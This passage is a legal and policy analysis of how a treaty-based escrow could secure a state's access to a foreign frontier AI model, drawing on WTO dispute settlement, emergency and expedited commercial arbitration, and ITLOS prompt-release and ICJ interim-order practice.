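The American position may also become the rule. Naidu reports that the United States is pressing, alongside the talks on WTO reform, to make the exception fully self-judging, and argues that only powerful countries could make much use of the resulting immunity. Naidu works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, many of which would be the targets of measures taken under the exception. But the argument also applies to AI access, since few states have a frontier model to withhold.

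An escrow agreement that copied the WTO's wording would raise the same dispute. If the provider alone judged its security interests, it could defeat nearly any claim by invoking them. The states could write the 2019 test into the agreement, so that a tribunal decides whether an emergency exists and whether the restriction is a plausible response to it. Alternatively, the agreement could let the provider cut off access whenever it believes its security requires this, but release the weights anyway. The tribunal would then not need to examine the provider's motives. A provider would probably accept these terms only for a model it was willing to let the beneficiary have.

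### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that it stopped working when the terms of two of its last three members ended. Filling the seats requires consensus, so one objection can keep them empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the 102nd proposal to start filling them, on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused.

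The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and it listed 56 examples at an October meeting. METI, Japan's economy ministry, summarises older American complaints, including that the body ignored its 90-day deadline and treated its own reports as precedents. These complaints have some substance, but they don't justify letting losing parties escape panel rulings in the meantime. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the deadlock to last for years.

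Under the dispute rules, members can't consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is over, so a party that appeals now can keep the report from ever taking effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void, and Naidu counts more than thirty cases, over half of them brought by developing countries. In the Inflation Reduction Act case, the United States did not contest that its tax credits broke the rules, and defended them only as protecting public morals. China began the case in March 2024 and won in January 2026, and the United States appealed 24 days later.

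Supporters of the appeal system do the same. On 21 November 2025, the European Union appealed a ruling on subsidies in a case brought by Indonesia. According to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to agree to a substitute for the Appellate Body.

That substitute is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise not to block rulings against one another by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body, and to send appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten instead. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reported in September that Cambodia had brought the membership to 62, covering 60.4% of world trade. The membership figure counts the EU and its 27 member states separately. China, Japan and the United Kingdom belong, but the United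 States was not on the March list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). A beneficiary that belongs to the MPIA and relies on a Chinese model could therefore get a final WTO ruling against China. If it relied on an American model, the United States could block a panel ruling in its favor by appealing.

WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, and held a session on the idea on 27 October 2026. Making reports final would stop a losing member from blocking one by appealing it, but any change to the rules would need American agreement.

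### Arbitration under Article 25

The MPIA rests on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two members replace the usual procedure with arbitration on terms they choose. The MPIA uses it for appeals, but members could also use it from the start of a dispute, putting a clearly defined question to arbitrators they choose and setting a deadline of thirty days. The parties must agree to abide by the award, which takes effect without adoption by the other members. Because there is no panel report, the loser cannot stall the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it.

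The *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) supplies a model text. Arbitrators are to issue an award within 90 days of the appeal and rule only on questions of law, though the parties may agree to change the procedure for their own case. The first award under the arrangement was issued on 21 December 2022 (Pauwelyn, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, 2023). Members only state that they intend to sign an arbitration agreement in each dispute, within 60 days after the panel is set up. An escrow agreement should avoid similar wording, because a provider could still back out of arbitration.

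The United States has used Article 25 itself. In 2001 it and the European Union asked arbitrators to value the harm from an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. Within four months, the arbitrators put the loss at about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid for three years, but more than two decades later it still had not changed the law.

Article 25 is a poor fit for the release decision because the WTO's dispute rules cover only its own agreements, not a separate escrow treaty. The ordinary WTO compliance rules, including the reasonable period to comply, also apply to the award. Two states could try to avoid these problems by putting the access promise into their WTO commitments and telling the custodian to act on the award at once. But they would have to negotiate nearly everything they need for a PCA tribunal, and also notify all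 other WTO members before the arbitration could start.

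## Emergency arbitrators and expedited arbitration

Commercial arbitration institutions offer two quick procedures. An emergency arbitrator is one person who can order temporary measures within days, before a tribunal exists. Expedited arbitration leads to a final award, usually within three to six months. Neither the PCA's 2012 rules nor ICSID's rules provide for an emergency arbitrator. A beneficiary that could have applied for one on 13 June 2026 would have had an order between 19 and 30 June, depending on the institution, while Fable 5 was still switched off. The order could have let the beneficiary use the model on the custodian's computers, but it should not have released the weights, because a release is irreversible.

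### Applying to the ICC

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris runs one of the largest arbitration institutions and has offered emergency arbitrators since 2012. The rules that the ICC (2026) put into force on 1 June set these limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Application, with a fee of $50,000 | Before the tribunal receives the case file |
| Appointment of the emergency arbitrator | Normally 2 days after the application arrives |
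| Timetable for the emergency case | Normally 2 days after the arbitrator receives the file |
| Challenge to the arbitrator | 3 days after notice of the appointment |
| Request for the main arbitration | 10 days after the application |
| Order | 15 days after the arbitrator receives the file |

On this timetable, an application made on 13 June would have led to an order by 30 June, the day the US government withdrew the controls. The President of the ICC's court, who appoints the arbitrator, can extend the last deadline.

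The parties undertake to obey the order, which lasts until the final award unless the tribunal changes or cancels it sooner. The tribunal can disregard any of the emergency arbitrator's findings. The emergency arbitrator can attach conditions to the order, and an obvious one for an escrow is that the custodian must run the developer's safety filters along with the model. Since June, an applicant can also proceed against someone who never signed the arbitration agreement, if the President thinks the agreement may bind them. This might allow an application against a developer that had not signed, though getting its signature beforehand is much safer.

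Fifteen days is long enough for a party to delete logs or demand its deposit back. The new rules therefore let the arbitrator issue a preliminary order forbidding a party to frustrate the application, before that party knows about the case. The ICC (2026) gives the risk that a party will hide assets or destroy evidence as a reason for proceeding without notice. Once the arbitrator has decided, the other party receives the papers, and if the order was granted, that party must immediately get a chance to contest it. Taylor and Lu, in *ICC 2026 Rules*, warn that national courts may not enforce these orders, although a party that ignores one risks adverse inferences and having to pay costs.

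Two states that set up an escrow by treaty probably can't use the emergency procedure, because it does not apply if the arbitration agreement "arises from a treaty or an investment protection law". Taylor and Lu and HSF Kramer both describe this as an exclusion for investment treaties, but the wording covers any treaty. The states could instead put the arbitration clause in a separate contract with the custodian and the developer, governed by the law of a neutral country. The provider would then argue that the contract exists only to carry out the treaty, and the President would have to decide from the application alone whether the procedure applies. The beneficiary should be able to find out before a cutoff whether it can use the procedure.

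### Singapore and Stockholm

The Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) introduced orders without notice in January 2025, seventeen months before the ICC. The emergency arbitrator has 24 hours from appointment to decide whether to grant one (Aceris Law's *Highlights of the SIAC Rules 2025*, 2024). The applicant must then tell the other side within 12 hours, or the order lapses after three days. Even if the applicant complies, the order ends after 14 days (Simmons & Simmons' *SIAC Rules 2025*). The ICC has no such cut-offs. For the main emergency decision, SIAC allows 24 hours to appoint the arbitrator (Fenwick Elliott's *SIAC introduces Seventh Edition of Rules*) and 14 days to rule (Mondaq's *New Rules Same Robustness*).

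The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm is much quicker. It appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours and expects a decision within five days of the arbitrator receiving the case. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026, *SCC Practice Note*) report that decisions in 2023–2025 took 5.3 days on average and that 80% met the limit. Staff monitor a dedicated mailbox in the evenings and at weekends, which would have mattered in June, when the Commerce Department's letter arrived late on a Friday.

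| | ICC | Singapore | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to appoint | Normally 2 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to decide | 15 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| Orders without notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline to start the main case | 10 days after the application | 7 days after the application | 30 days after the decision |
| Decision on an application made on 13 June 2026 | 30 June | 28 June | 19 June |

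Stockholm's emergency rules also apply to disputes under investment treaties, as the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Emergency Arbitrators Decisions in Investment Treaty Disputes at the SCC* (2024) points out. Investors brought the published emergency cases against governments, so a case between two states would be new. Under the Stockholm rules, an emergency decision lapses if the tribunal has not received the case within 90 days. That rule would need changing, because a provider could end the beneficiary's temporary access by delaying the tribunal's formation.

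### How often applicants succeed

The ICC had handled 287 emergency applications by May 2026, or about twenty a year, but that total does not reveal how many succeeded. Stockholm publishes its outcomes:

| Outcome in Stockholm | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in full | 8 | 2 |
| Granted in part | 3 | 3 |
| Denied | 10 | 5 |
| Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction | 1 | 1 |

Applicants got at least part of what they wanted in 16 of 33 cases, or 48%. Lowther and Hummelmose see a lower success rate in the later period, but with only eleven cases, the fall in full grants could easily be due to chance.

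Emergency arbitrators in Stockholm usually apply conditions like those in the PCA's rules on interim measures, and also ask whether the matter is urgent. Most applications fail because the arbitrator finds no risk of irreparable harm. Arbitrators found no such risk in six of the nine commercial cases from 2023–2025, often because damages could later compensate for the loss.

One of those six resembles a cutoff. A Swedish company had a contractual right to buy another company's product, and the seller announced that the buyer no longer met the conditions. The buyer accused the seller of changing the conditions and asked for an order stopping sales to anyone else. The seller replied that it could still supply the buyer after other sales and that deliveries were a long way off. The arbitrator refused the order, partly because it would have affected other customers who were not in the case.

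A beneficiary asking for hosted access would have a stronger case, since running a stored copy takes nothing away from the developer's other customers. It would still have to show harm that money can't repair. It could point to attacks on its networks that a better model would have helped it stop, and the provider would answer that the beneficiary can rent other models. The states can avoid this argument by agreeing that any denial of the promised access counts as irreparable harm.

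They should also set the standard of proof themselves, because emergency arbitrators don't agree on it. One emergency arbitrator in Stockholm thought the threshold should be considerably higher than for a tribunal, which can revise its own interim orders. Others accept a reasonable possibility of success, which may be well below 50%. By the threshold *R* / (*R* + *F*), granting access at a 30% chance of success makes sense only if the harm from granting it wrongly is less than about three sevenths of the harm from refusing it wrongly. That may well be true of two weeks' filtered use on the custodian's computers, but a provider is more likely to sign an agreement that sets the standard at "more likely than not".

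A request to preserve evidence has to be specific. Another Stockholm arbitrator refused to order a party to keep "any evidence relevant to the dispute" because the phrase was too vague to enforce. If the agreement lists the developer's logs by type, the beneficiary can name those types in its request.

### Emergency orders against Moldova and Ukraine

The first emergency case against a state was *TSIKInvest v Moldova* in 2014, according to *Emergency Arbitration in the Investor State Dispute Settlement Cases*. Two more Russian investors brought cases against Moldova in 2016. The first, *Evrobalt*, arose after Moldova's central bank suspended the rights of certain shareholders in a commercial bank and gave them three months to sell, according to Aceris Law. Evrobalt applied for emergency relief only eight days after notifying the government of the dispute. On 30 May the arbitrator found a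 sufficient basis for jurisdiction but declined to suspend the measures (Athanasiou-Ioannou and Alonso Massa, 2016, *Evrobalt LLC v The Republic of Moldova*). On 14 June the arbitrator in *Kompozit* reached the opposite result on similar facts (CIS Arbitration Forum, *Opposite Results in Two SCC Emergency Arbitrations*).

The treaty required investors to try to negotiate first. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Emergency Relief in Investment Arbitration* notes that the arbitrators in all three cases let the investor apply anyway, in *TSIKInvest* because waiting would have been unfair and in the other two because talks would have been futile. Ukrainian courts were less lenient.

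In 2014 Ukraine raised its royalty on natural gas production from 28% to 55%. The British company JKX Oil & Gas applied to the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce for an emergency arbitrator in early January 2015. On 14 January the arbitrator ordered Ukraine not to charge JKX more than 28% until a tribunal had considered interim measures (USUBC's *Ukraine’s Supreme Court pulls the plug on JKX emergency award enforcement*). Ukraine did not comply, so JKX asked the Ukrainian courts to enforce the order.

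*Ukraine* (Kliuchkovskyi and Volkov, 2018) describes the attempt to enforce the order in Ukrainian courts. A Kyiv court agreed to enforce it in June 2015. An appeal court reversed that decision in September, and a higher court sent the case back in February 2016 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *JKX vs. Ukraine*). In 2018 the Supreme Court finally refused enforcement, holding that letting arbitrators vary a tax would violate public policy. JKX had also sent its notice of dispute to the president's office instead of the justice ministry, so in the court's view the three-month negotiation period had never begun. The ministry had not taken part in the emergency hearing because the papers arrived over the New Year holiday.

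The Supreme Court did accept that an emergency decision can be an award under the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign awards. It refused to enforce this one on the convention's ordinary grounds, so a Ukrainian court might still enforce another.

The next attempt at enforcement also failed. On 28 August 2019 an emergency arbitrator told Ukraine to halt the forced sale of Prominvestbank shares belonging to VEB.RF, a Russian state development corporation. Ukraine was selling the shares to collect compensation a PCA tribunal had ordered Russia to pay. S&P Global reported that the sale went ahead in March 2020. Six months later the Kyiv Court of Appeal (2020) refused to enforce the emergency order because stopping the sale would have obstructed the PCA award. It also held that Ukraine had never consented to emergency arbitration, since its 1998 treaty with Russia predated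 Stockholm's emergency rules by more than a decade. The emergency arbitrator in *Kompozit LLC v. Republic of Moldova* had taken the opposite view of treaties older than the rules (Transnational Dispute Management, 2016). Asters' *Ukraine enforcement of SCC emergency arbitrator award* reports that Ukraine's Supreme Court partly reversed the lower court in January 2021 but still refused enforcement.

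New escrow agreements can prevent several of these problems by expressly naming the emergency procedure, removing any requirement to negotiate before applying and specifying which office receives the papers. The remaining problem is that both orders directed Ukraine on how to use its own powers, and only Ukraine could carry them out. An order directing the US government to lift an export control would probably be no more effective, so the beneficiary should ask for an order addressed to the custodian.

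### A final award in two to four months

The ICC's expedited procedure allows six months from the first case management conference to the award. It applies automatically to claims of up to $4 million under new agreements, and parties to larger disputes can choose it. Since 2017 the ICC has administered 1,034 such cases and issued 591 awards. The other 443 include cases still in progress, so the figures don't show how many cases end without an award. They also don't show how many awards are late. HSF Kramer notes that tribunals routinely missed the former six-month limit for ordinary ICC cases.

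The 2026 rules add a highly expedited procedure, which applies only if the parties choose it. The claimant files its full case and evidence at the start. The respondent has 30 days to file its defence, and the two sides have 20 days to agree on a sole arbitrator before the ICC appoints one. The first conference follows within seven days of the arbitrator receiving the file, and the award is due three months after that. Homburger's *Revised ICC Arbitration Rules* estimates that the whole case takes roughly four months, so a claim filed on 13 June would have led to an award in mid-October.

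This procedure has no exclusion for treaties, so two states could use it even though the ICC's emergency arbitrator is closed to them. The ICC (2026) recommends it for simple commercial disputes and for separate parts of larger ones, including technology disputes. A complete shutdown might qualify, but a suspected switch to a slightly weaker model almost certainly would not. Nobody can join the case later, so a beneficiary that wanted the award to bind the developer and the custodian would have to name both at the outset. The President can extend the deadline for the award, and the ICC's court can move the case to a slower procedure.

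UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, has published a model clause for highly expedited arbitration that parties can copy into their agreement to get a faster timetable (UNCITRAL 2024). The parties have seven days to agree on an arbitrator after one side proposes a name. If they fail, the appointing authority, by default the Secretary-General of the PCA, chooses one. The arbitrator consults the parties within seven days and issues the award within 45 days of appointment, extendable to 90. If the beneficiary had proposed a name on 13 June and the appointing authority had needed five days, the award would have been due on 9 August, or on 23 September with the full extension.

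The clause comes in two versions. In one, the arbitrator can ask for more than 90 days in exceptional circumstances. In the other, 90 days is final, and UNCITRAL warns that courts in some countries might refuse to enforce a late award or set it aside. A provider that expected to lose would have an incentive to cause delay in the last week. The agreement could remove much of that incentive by requiring the custodian to provide hosted access from day 90 until the award arrives, unless the beneficiary caused the delay.

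The ICC and UNCITRAL both let parties agree to an award without reasons. This saves time, but UNCITRAL warns that some courts may set such an award aside, and a government that has lost control of a model will want to know why. The arbitrator could give brief reasons with the ruling.

UNCITRAL also cautions that the fast timetable may not suit complex technical cases. The UNCITRAL (2024) collection includes companion clauses on independent technical advisers, who could explain the test results to the arbitrator, and on adjudication, which produces a quick decision that a later arbitration can reverse. Two states might keep the 45-day limit for total shutdowns and allow 90 days for claims that service has got worse.

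### Is five days a fair hearing?

A government may need more than five days to find the right officials, clear secret evidence for use and get several ministries to agree on a position. In the VEB.RF case, the Kyiv Court of Appeal found that three of Ukraine's five days were non-working days, a weekend and the Monday given off because Independence Day fell on the Saturday. It concluded that Ukraine had been unable to present its case properly, which is a ground under the New York Convention for refusing enforcement.

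Defenders of emergency arbitration reply that the order is temporary and the tribunal can reverse it. This is a good answer for a few days of hosted access, but it gets weaker as the weeks pass. A beneficiary that has used the model for two months to search its networks for flaws keeps what it has found even if it loses the arbitration.

The deadlines can also be extended. When a Hong Kong company told a Stockholm arbitrator that it couldn't answer for a week, the arbitrator obtained three extra days and received its defence in time. In an investment case, the parties filed 115 pages of argument and 132 factual exhibits before the emergency award. But an arbitrator does not have to wait for a party that stays away. In a trademark dispute, a Russian company sent one e-mail objecting to jurisdiction, and its supposed legal director joined a call only to say he had no authority to act for it.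 The arbitrator found that the company had been given a fair opportunity to respond and ruled against it four days after receiving the case.

A provider state usually chooses when to impose a restriction, so its lawyers can also draft the defence before the letter goes out. That doesn't help if a software fault stops the service and the beneficiary files on a public holiday. The agreement should therefore require an office in each capital to accept papers every day of the year, and guarantee the respondent at least three working days to answer. Over a long weekend, the guarantee might extend Stockholm's five days to seven or eight.

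Orders without notice are harder to defend, because the arbitrator decides before hearing the other side. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ICC expands emergency arbitration and introduces ‘ex parte’ preliminary orders* think the ICC's version strikes a "calibrated balance", since the hearing follows at once. In an escrow case, such an order should only stop the developer from deleting logs and the custodian from returning or destroying the deposit. If the order turns out to be a mistake, the provider has lost almost nothing. Hosted access should wait until the provider has had its three working days.

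## Prompt release and interim orders at international courts

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a permanent court in Hamburg, can order a state to release a foreign ship. It has ruled on eight applications for release since 1997, taking at most 31 days for each. The procedure is a good template for deciding whether a beneficiary gets temporary access to an AI model, but a poor one for releasing the weights, because it relies on money to make up for a mistake.

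### How prompt release works

A coastal state may arrest foreign ships that break its fishing laws within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it must release the ship and crew promptly once someone posts a reasonable bond. If it doesn't, Article 292 lets the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, take the matter to court. The two states have ten days from the detention to agree on a court. If they can't agree, the flag state can apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) without the coastal state's consent.

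ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews* sets out the timetable. The application takes priority over all other cases, and the hearing must open within 15 days. The detaining state must file any answer at least 96 hours before the hearing. Each side normally gets one day to speak, and the judges rule within 14 days of the hearing's end. If the flag state wins, they set the amount and form of the bond. The detaining state's own courts, not ITLOS, decide whether the ship broke the law.

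States have made ten applications, of which two ended without a judgment. The table shows the other eight, with dates from ITLOS's *Citations* and Cogliati-Bantz (2009).

| Ship and detaining state | Filed | Judgment | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga*, Guinea | 13 November 1997 | 4 December 1997 | 21 | Release for $400,000 plus the fuel Guinea had unloaded |
| *Camouco*, France | 17 January 2000 | 7 February 2000 | 21 | Release for 8 million francs (France wanted 20 million) |
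| *Monte Confurco*, France | 27 November 2000 | 18 December 2000 | 21 | Release for 18 million francs (France wanted 56.4 million) |
| *Grand Prince*, France | 21 March 2001 | 20 April 2001 | 30 | No jurisdiction, because Belize had not proved it was the flag state |
| *Volga*, Australia | 2 December 2002 | 23 December 2002 | 21 | Release for A$1.92 million (Australia wanted A$3.33 million) |
| *Juno Trader*, Guinea-Bissau | 18 November 2004 | 18 December 2004 | 30 | Release for €300,000 on top of a fine already paid |
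| *Hoshinmaru*, Russia | 6 July 2007 | 6 August 2007 | 31 | Release for 10 million roubles (Russia wanted 22 million) |
| *Tomimaru*, Russia | 6 July 2007 | 6 August 2007 | 31 | Nothing left to decide, because Russia had confiscated the ship |

If an escrow agreement had copied this procedure, an ally that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 could have filed on 22 June and expected a ruling between 13 and 23 July, after access returned on 1 July. Naming the court in the agreement would have removed the ten-day wait, but the ruling would still have come after that date.

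### The *Hoshinmaru*

On 1 June 2007 a Russian patrol boat stopped the Japanese fishing boat *Hoshinmaru* off Kamchatka. According to ITLOS's *The "Hoshinmaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007), the boat had a licence to catch 101.8 tons of sockeye salmon. Inspectors found sockeye under a layer of cheaper chum salmon, and Russia accused the captain of recording about 20 tons of sockeye as chum. Russia took the boat to port and did not respond to Japan's repeated requests to set a bond.

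Japan applied to ITLOS on 6 July. Russia told Japan the same day that it was working out a bond, and a week later set it at 25 million roubles, about $980,000. Russia then argued that the case had become pointless, but the judges said the dispute had only narrowed to whether the amount was reasonable. An escrow agreement needs a similar rule. Otherwise a provider could restore a little access just before the hearing and claim that nothing remained to be decided. Access can return in part, as it did on 26 June, when Washington cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

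During the hearing Russia reduced its figure to 22 million roubles. The boat accounted for 11.35 million and compensation for the fish, at 1,250 roubles each, for another 7.9 million. The rest was the maximum fines and costs. Japan thought the bond should be no more than 8 million. The judges unanimously set it at 10 million. They thought it unreasonable to assume the maximum fines and the loss of a boat with a valid licence, but they considered false catch records more than a technicality. They gave no calculation for the figure.

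The owner could pay in cash or provide a bank guarantee. Under the guarantee, the bank would pay the amount finally awarded by a Russian court, up to the limit, after receiving a written demand and a certified copy of the ruling. The bank would not have to judge the dispute over salmon itself. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2007) reported that the owner had sent the money by 15 August and that Russia received it on 16 August. Russia released the boat that day, 76 days after stopping it, including the 35 days Japan took to file.

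Compliance was much slower in the first case. Guinea kept the tanker *Saiga* for 80 days after the other side posted the security, partly because the two states disagreed about how to carry out the judgment. ITLOS's *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016) records that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the flag state, returned to the tribunal in January 1998 to ask it to order Guinea to comply. The tribunal later declined to find a breach because the delay was not entirely Guinea's fault. If an escrow agreement requires a bank guarantee, an annex should set out its exact wording.

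### Confiscating or moving the ship

Japan lost the case it filed over the *Tomimaru* on the same day. A Russian city court had confiscated that boat in December 2006 as a penalty for illegal fishing, and a higher court had upheld the decision in January. On 26 July 2007, after the ITLOS hearing closed, Russia told the judges that its Supreme Court had rejected a further complaint. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in Case No 15* (2007) explains that prompt release applies to temporary detention and that the confiscation had made this detention permanent. Ordering the boat's release would have contradicted the Russian courts' final decision.

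The judges warned states not to confiscate ships in "unjustified haste" or in order to block an application. But Japan had waited six months after the city court's decision and did not accuse Russia of either. A provider state could try something similar by passing a law that makes the deposited weights government property. The escrow agreement should provide that no change of ownership after the deposit affects the beneficiary's claim. Keeping the weights outside that state's territory would also make such a law harder to enforce.

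In 2022 Equatorial Guinea defeated an application for the prompt release of a tanker by transferring the ship to Nigeria. It had held the *Heroic Idun* and its 26 crew since August, and on 10 November the Marshall Islands applied to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for their release. According to ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" Case (Marshall Islands v. Equatorial Guinea), Prompt Release*, the tribunal's president set a hearing date on 11 November, and Equatorial Guinea handed over the ship and crew the same day, so the Marshall Islands had to drop the case.

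Nigeria released the *Heroic Idun* and its crew in May 2023 after the owner paid $15 million (The Maritime Executive's *Flag State Sues Equatorial Guinea for Illegal Seizure of Heroic Idun*). Three years later, an ITLOS chamber ruled that Equatorial Guinea's detention of the ship had been unlawful and awarded $14 million in compensation (The Maritime Executive's *UN Tribunal Awards 14M in Compensation for 2022 Seizure of VLCC*). In an escrow, filing a claim should automatically bar the custodian from moving, returning or deleting the weights, so that they are still in place when the tribunal rules.

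### Why ITLOS can rule in a month

Russia could not refuse the jurisdiction of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2007, because it had accepted Article 292 when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Two states can give the same kind of advance consent in an escrow treaty.

The ITLOS judges are also already in office. Nineteen of them heard the *Hoshinmaru* case, and the hearing opened 13 days after Japan filed. Two states can't set up a permanent court for one agreement, and ITLOS isn't a realistic choice because an AI escrow has too little to do with the sea. The states could instead name the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in their treaty or pay arbitrators to stay available.

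The narrow question also saves time. A ship tied up in a foreign port is plainly detained, so the parties mostly argue about the bond. A total shutdown of an AI service is nearly as easy to establish, but a suspected model substitution is harder. ITLOS also requires little proof at this stage. In the *Saiga* case, it admitted the application because the alleged breach was "arguable or sufficiently plausible", though nine of the 21 judges voted against admitting it.

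Leaving out the merits saves the most time. Russian courts didn't have to rush to decide whether the *Hoshinmaru*'s captain was guilty, since the boat was free in the meantime. A decision on hosted access can also leave out the merits, but a decision to release the weights must consider them because release is irreversible.

### What a bond can repair

A bond lets judges release a ship before anyone knows who is right. If the owner later loses in the domestic courts, the detaining state collects its fines from the bond. The state can also arrest the ship again if it returns. France caught the *Camouco* again in 2002, two years after the ITLOS judgment, when it was sailing under a different name.

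Released weights can't be recovered like this, but a bond could still discourage weak claims. Let *G* be what the weights are worth to the beneficiary, *B* the bond it forfeits if the tribunal later rejects its claim, and *p* its chance of winning. The beneficiary keeps the benefit of the weights even if it loses, so claiming them pays whenever *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or

*p* > 1 − *G* / *B*

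The bond has to be four times what the weights are worth to the beneficiary to discourage claims with less than a 75% chance of success, and ten times to discourage those with less than a 90% chance. A government that values the weights at $1 billion would have to deposit $4 billion or $10 billion. Small states that depend on foreign AI could rarely afford that. A government that expects to be attacked would pay almost anything.

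Money would also go only to the provider or the developer. It could compensate a company for lost sales if the parties had agreed how to value them, but it would not compensate a hospital attacked by criminals who had stolen the released copy. A bond works better for hosted access, because the custodian can end that access and much of the loss would be unpaid fees.

The states should agree on a formula for the bond, whatever the asset. In all four cases in the table where the detaining state had named a figure and ITLOS ordered release, the judges set the bond at between 32% and 58% of that figure. In *Hoshinmaru*, the tribunal said that an agreed procedure for setting bonds can help prevent disputes.

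The escrow agreement should depart from ITLOS practice by letting the tribunal impose conditions on future conduct, such as safety filters, usage logs and a ban on copying, because these protect a provider better than money does. In the *Volga* case, Australia wanted part of the security to guarantee that the ship would obey fishing rules in future, and the judges held that this was not a bond.

### Interim orders

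An international court can also order a state to do or stop doing something until the final judgment. ITLOS can make such an order even when the dispute is going to an arbitral tribunal that does not exist yet. As with emergency arbitrators, the applicant must show an apparent basis for jurisdiction, a plausible claim and an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

| Case | Request | Order | Days | What the court ordered | What happened |
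|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARA Libertad*, Argentina v. Ghana (ITLOS) | 14 November 2012 | 15 December 2012 | 31 | Release of a navy ship, without a bond | The ship left four days later |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, Netherlands v. Russia (ITLOS) | 21 October 2013 | 22 November 2013 | 32 | Release of a ship and 30 people for a €3.6 million guarantee | Russia rejected the order, and the ship left in August 2014 |
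| Seabed mining companies v. International Seabed Authority (ITLOS) | 5 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 | 43 | A fair inquiry, but no suspension of it | The Authority said it would abide by its obligations |
| Argentina v. United Kingdom (ITLOS) | 13 October 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 46 | Nothing | |
| *LaGrand*, Germany v. United States (ICJ) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | A stay of execution for a German prisoner | Arizona executed him that day |
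| Timor-Leste v. Australia (ICJ) | 17 December 2013 | 3 March 2014 | 76 | Seized documents and data to stay sealed | Australia returned them in 2015 |
| *Jadhav*, India v. Pakistan (ICJ) | 8 May 2017 | 18 May 2017 | 10 | A stay of execution for an Indian prisoner | Pakistan did not execute him |
| Iran v. United States (ICJ) | 16 July 2018 | 3 October 2018 | 79 | An end to obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts | Washington announced that day that it was ending the treaty |
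| Ukraine v. Russia (ICJ) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Suspension of the invasion | Russia continued it |

A Ghanaian court had seized the *ARA Libertad* for an American investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. Ghana's government had little to lose by letting the ship go. Russia had seized the *Arctic Sunrise* itself, after a Greenpeace protest at a Russian oil platform. Russia denied that ITLOS had jurisdiction and did not attend the hearing. The people on board were freed through Russian bail decisions and an amnesty, and an arbitral tribunal later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a neutral custodian would be closer to Ghana's position than to Russia's, because it would be holding something that others were fighting over.

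### The requests of 2026

In June 2026 two mining companies, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, asked ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber to halt an inquiry into whether they had broken their exploration contracts. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, was running the inquiry. The chamber's president issued a direction before the hearing, and the Authority asked the judges to withdraw it.

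ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) explains that, in the Nauru company's case, the judges would rule only on whether the International Seabed Authority (ISA) was treating the company fairly, not on how it used its discretion. They let the inquiry continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and clarify its questions. Both sides had to report on compliance by 31 August. ISA's *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that the orders did not prejudge the claims.

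A beneficiary that asked for hosted access might likewise not get it. The tribunal's rules allow it to order something other than what the applicant requested, so it might only order the provider to explain its restrictions more fully. The escrow agreement should specify hosted access as the interim measure if the claim is plausible. The companies could at least sue in their own names, because the convention gives seabed contractors access to the chamber. Only states can be parties at the ICJ, which would exclude the developer and a private custodian.

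Argentina had even less success when it asked ITLOS to suspend a British-authorised oil project near the Falkland Islands. Tobin and Miller (2026) reported in *Argentina's bid to stop UK oil activity near Falklands rejected* that the judges refused by 18 votes to 3. According to MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026), the judges found no apparent basis for jurisdiction because they would have had to decide who owns the islands. A provider state could likewise claim that an escrow dispute is really about its national security, which is another reason not to make release depend on the state's motives.

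The case also shows that a standing court can act before a hearing. ITLOS's *Case Concerning Hydrocarbon Exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026) records that on 28 October the president called on both states to avoid any step that might hinder a later order. A similar call could help protect a developer's logs, but this one came 15 days after the request, by which time an emergency arbitrator in Stockholm would normally have ruled.

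### Do states obey the ICJ's interim orders?

The ICJ settled in its 2001 *LaGrand* judgment that its interim orders are binding. In that judgment and five later ones, it found that a state had disobeyed an interim order: the United States (twice), Uganda, Serbia, Nicaragua and Russia. These findings show that a binding order is not enough to make a state give up something it badly wants, but they don't give a compliance rate, because many cases end before the Court rules on compliance.

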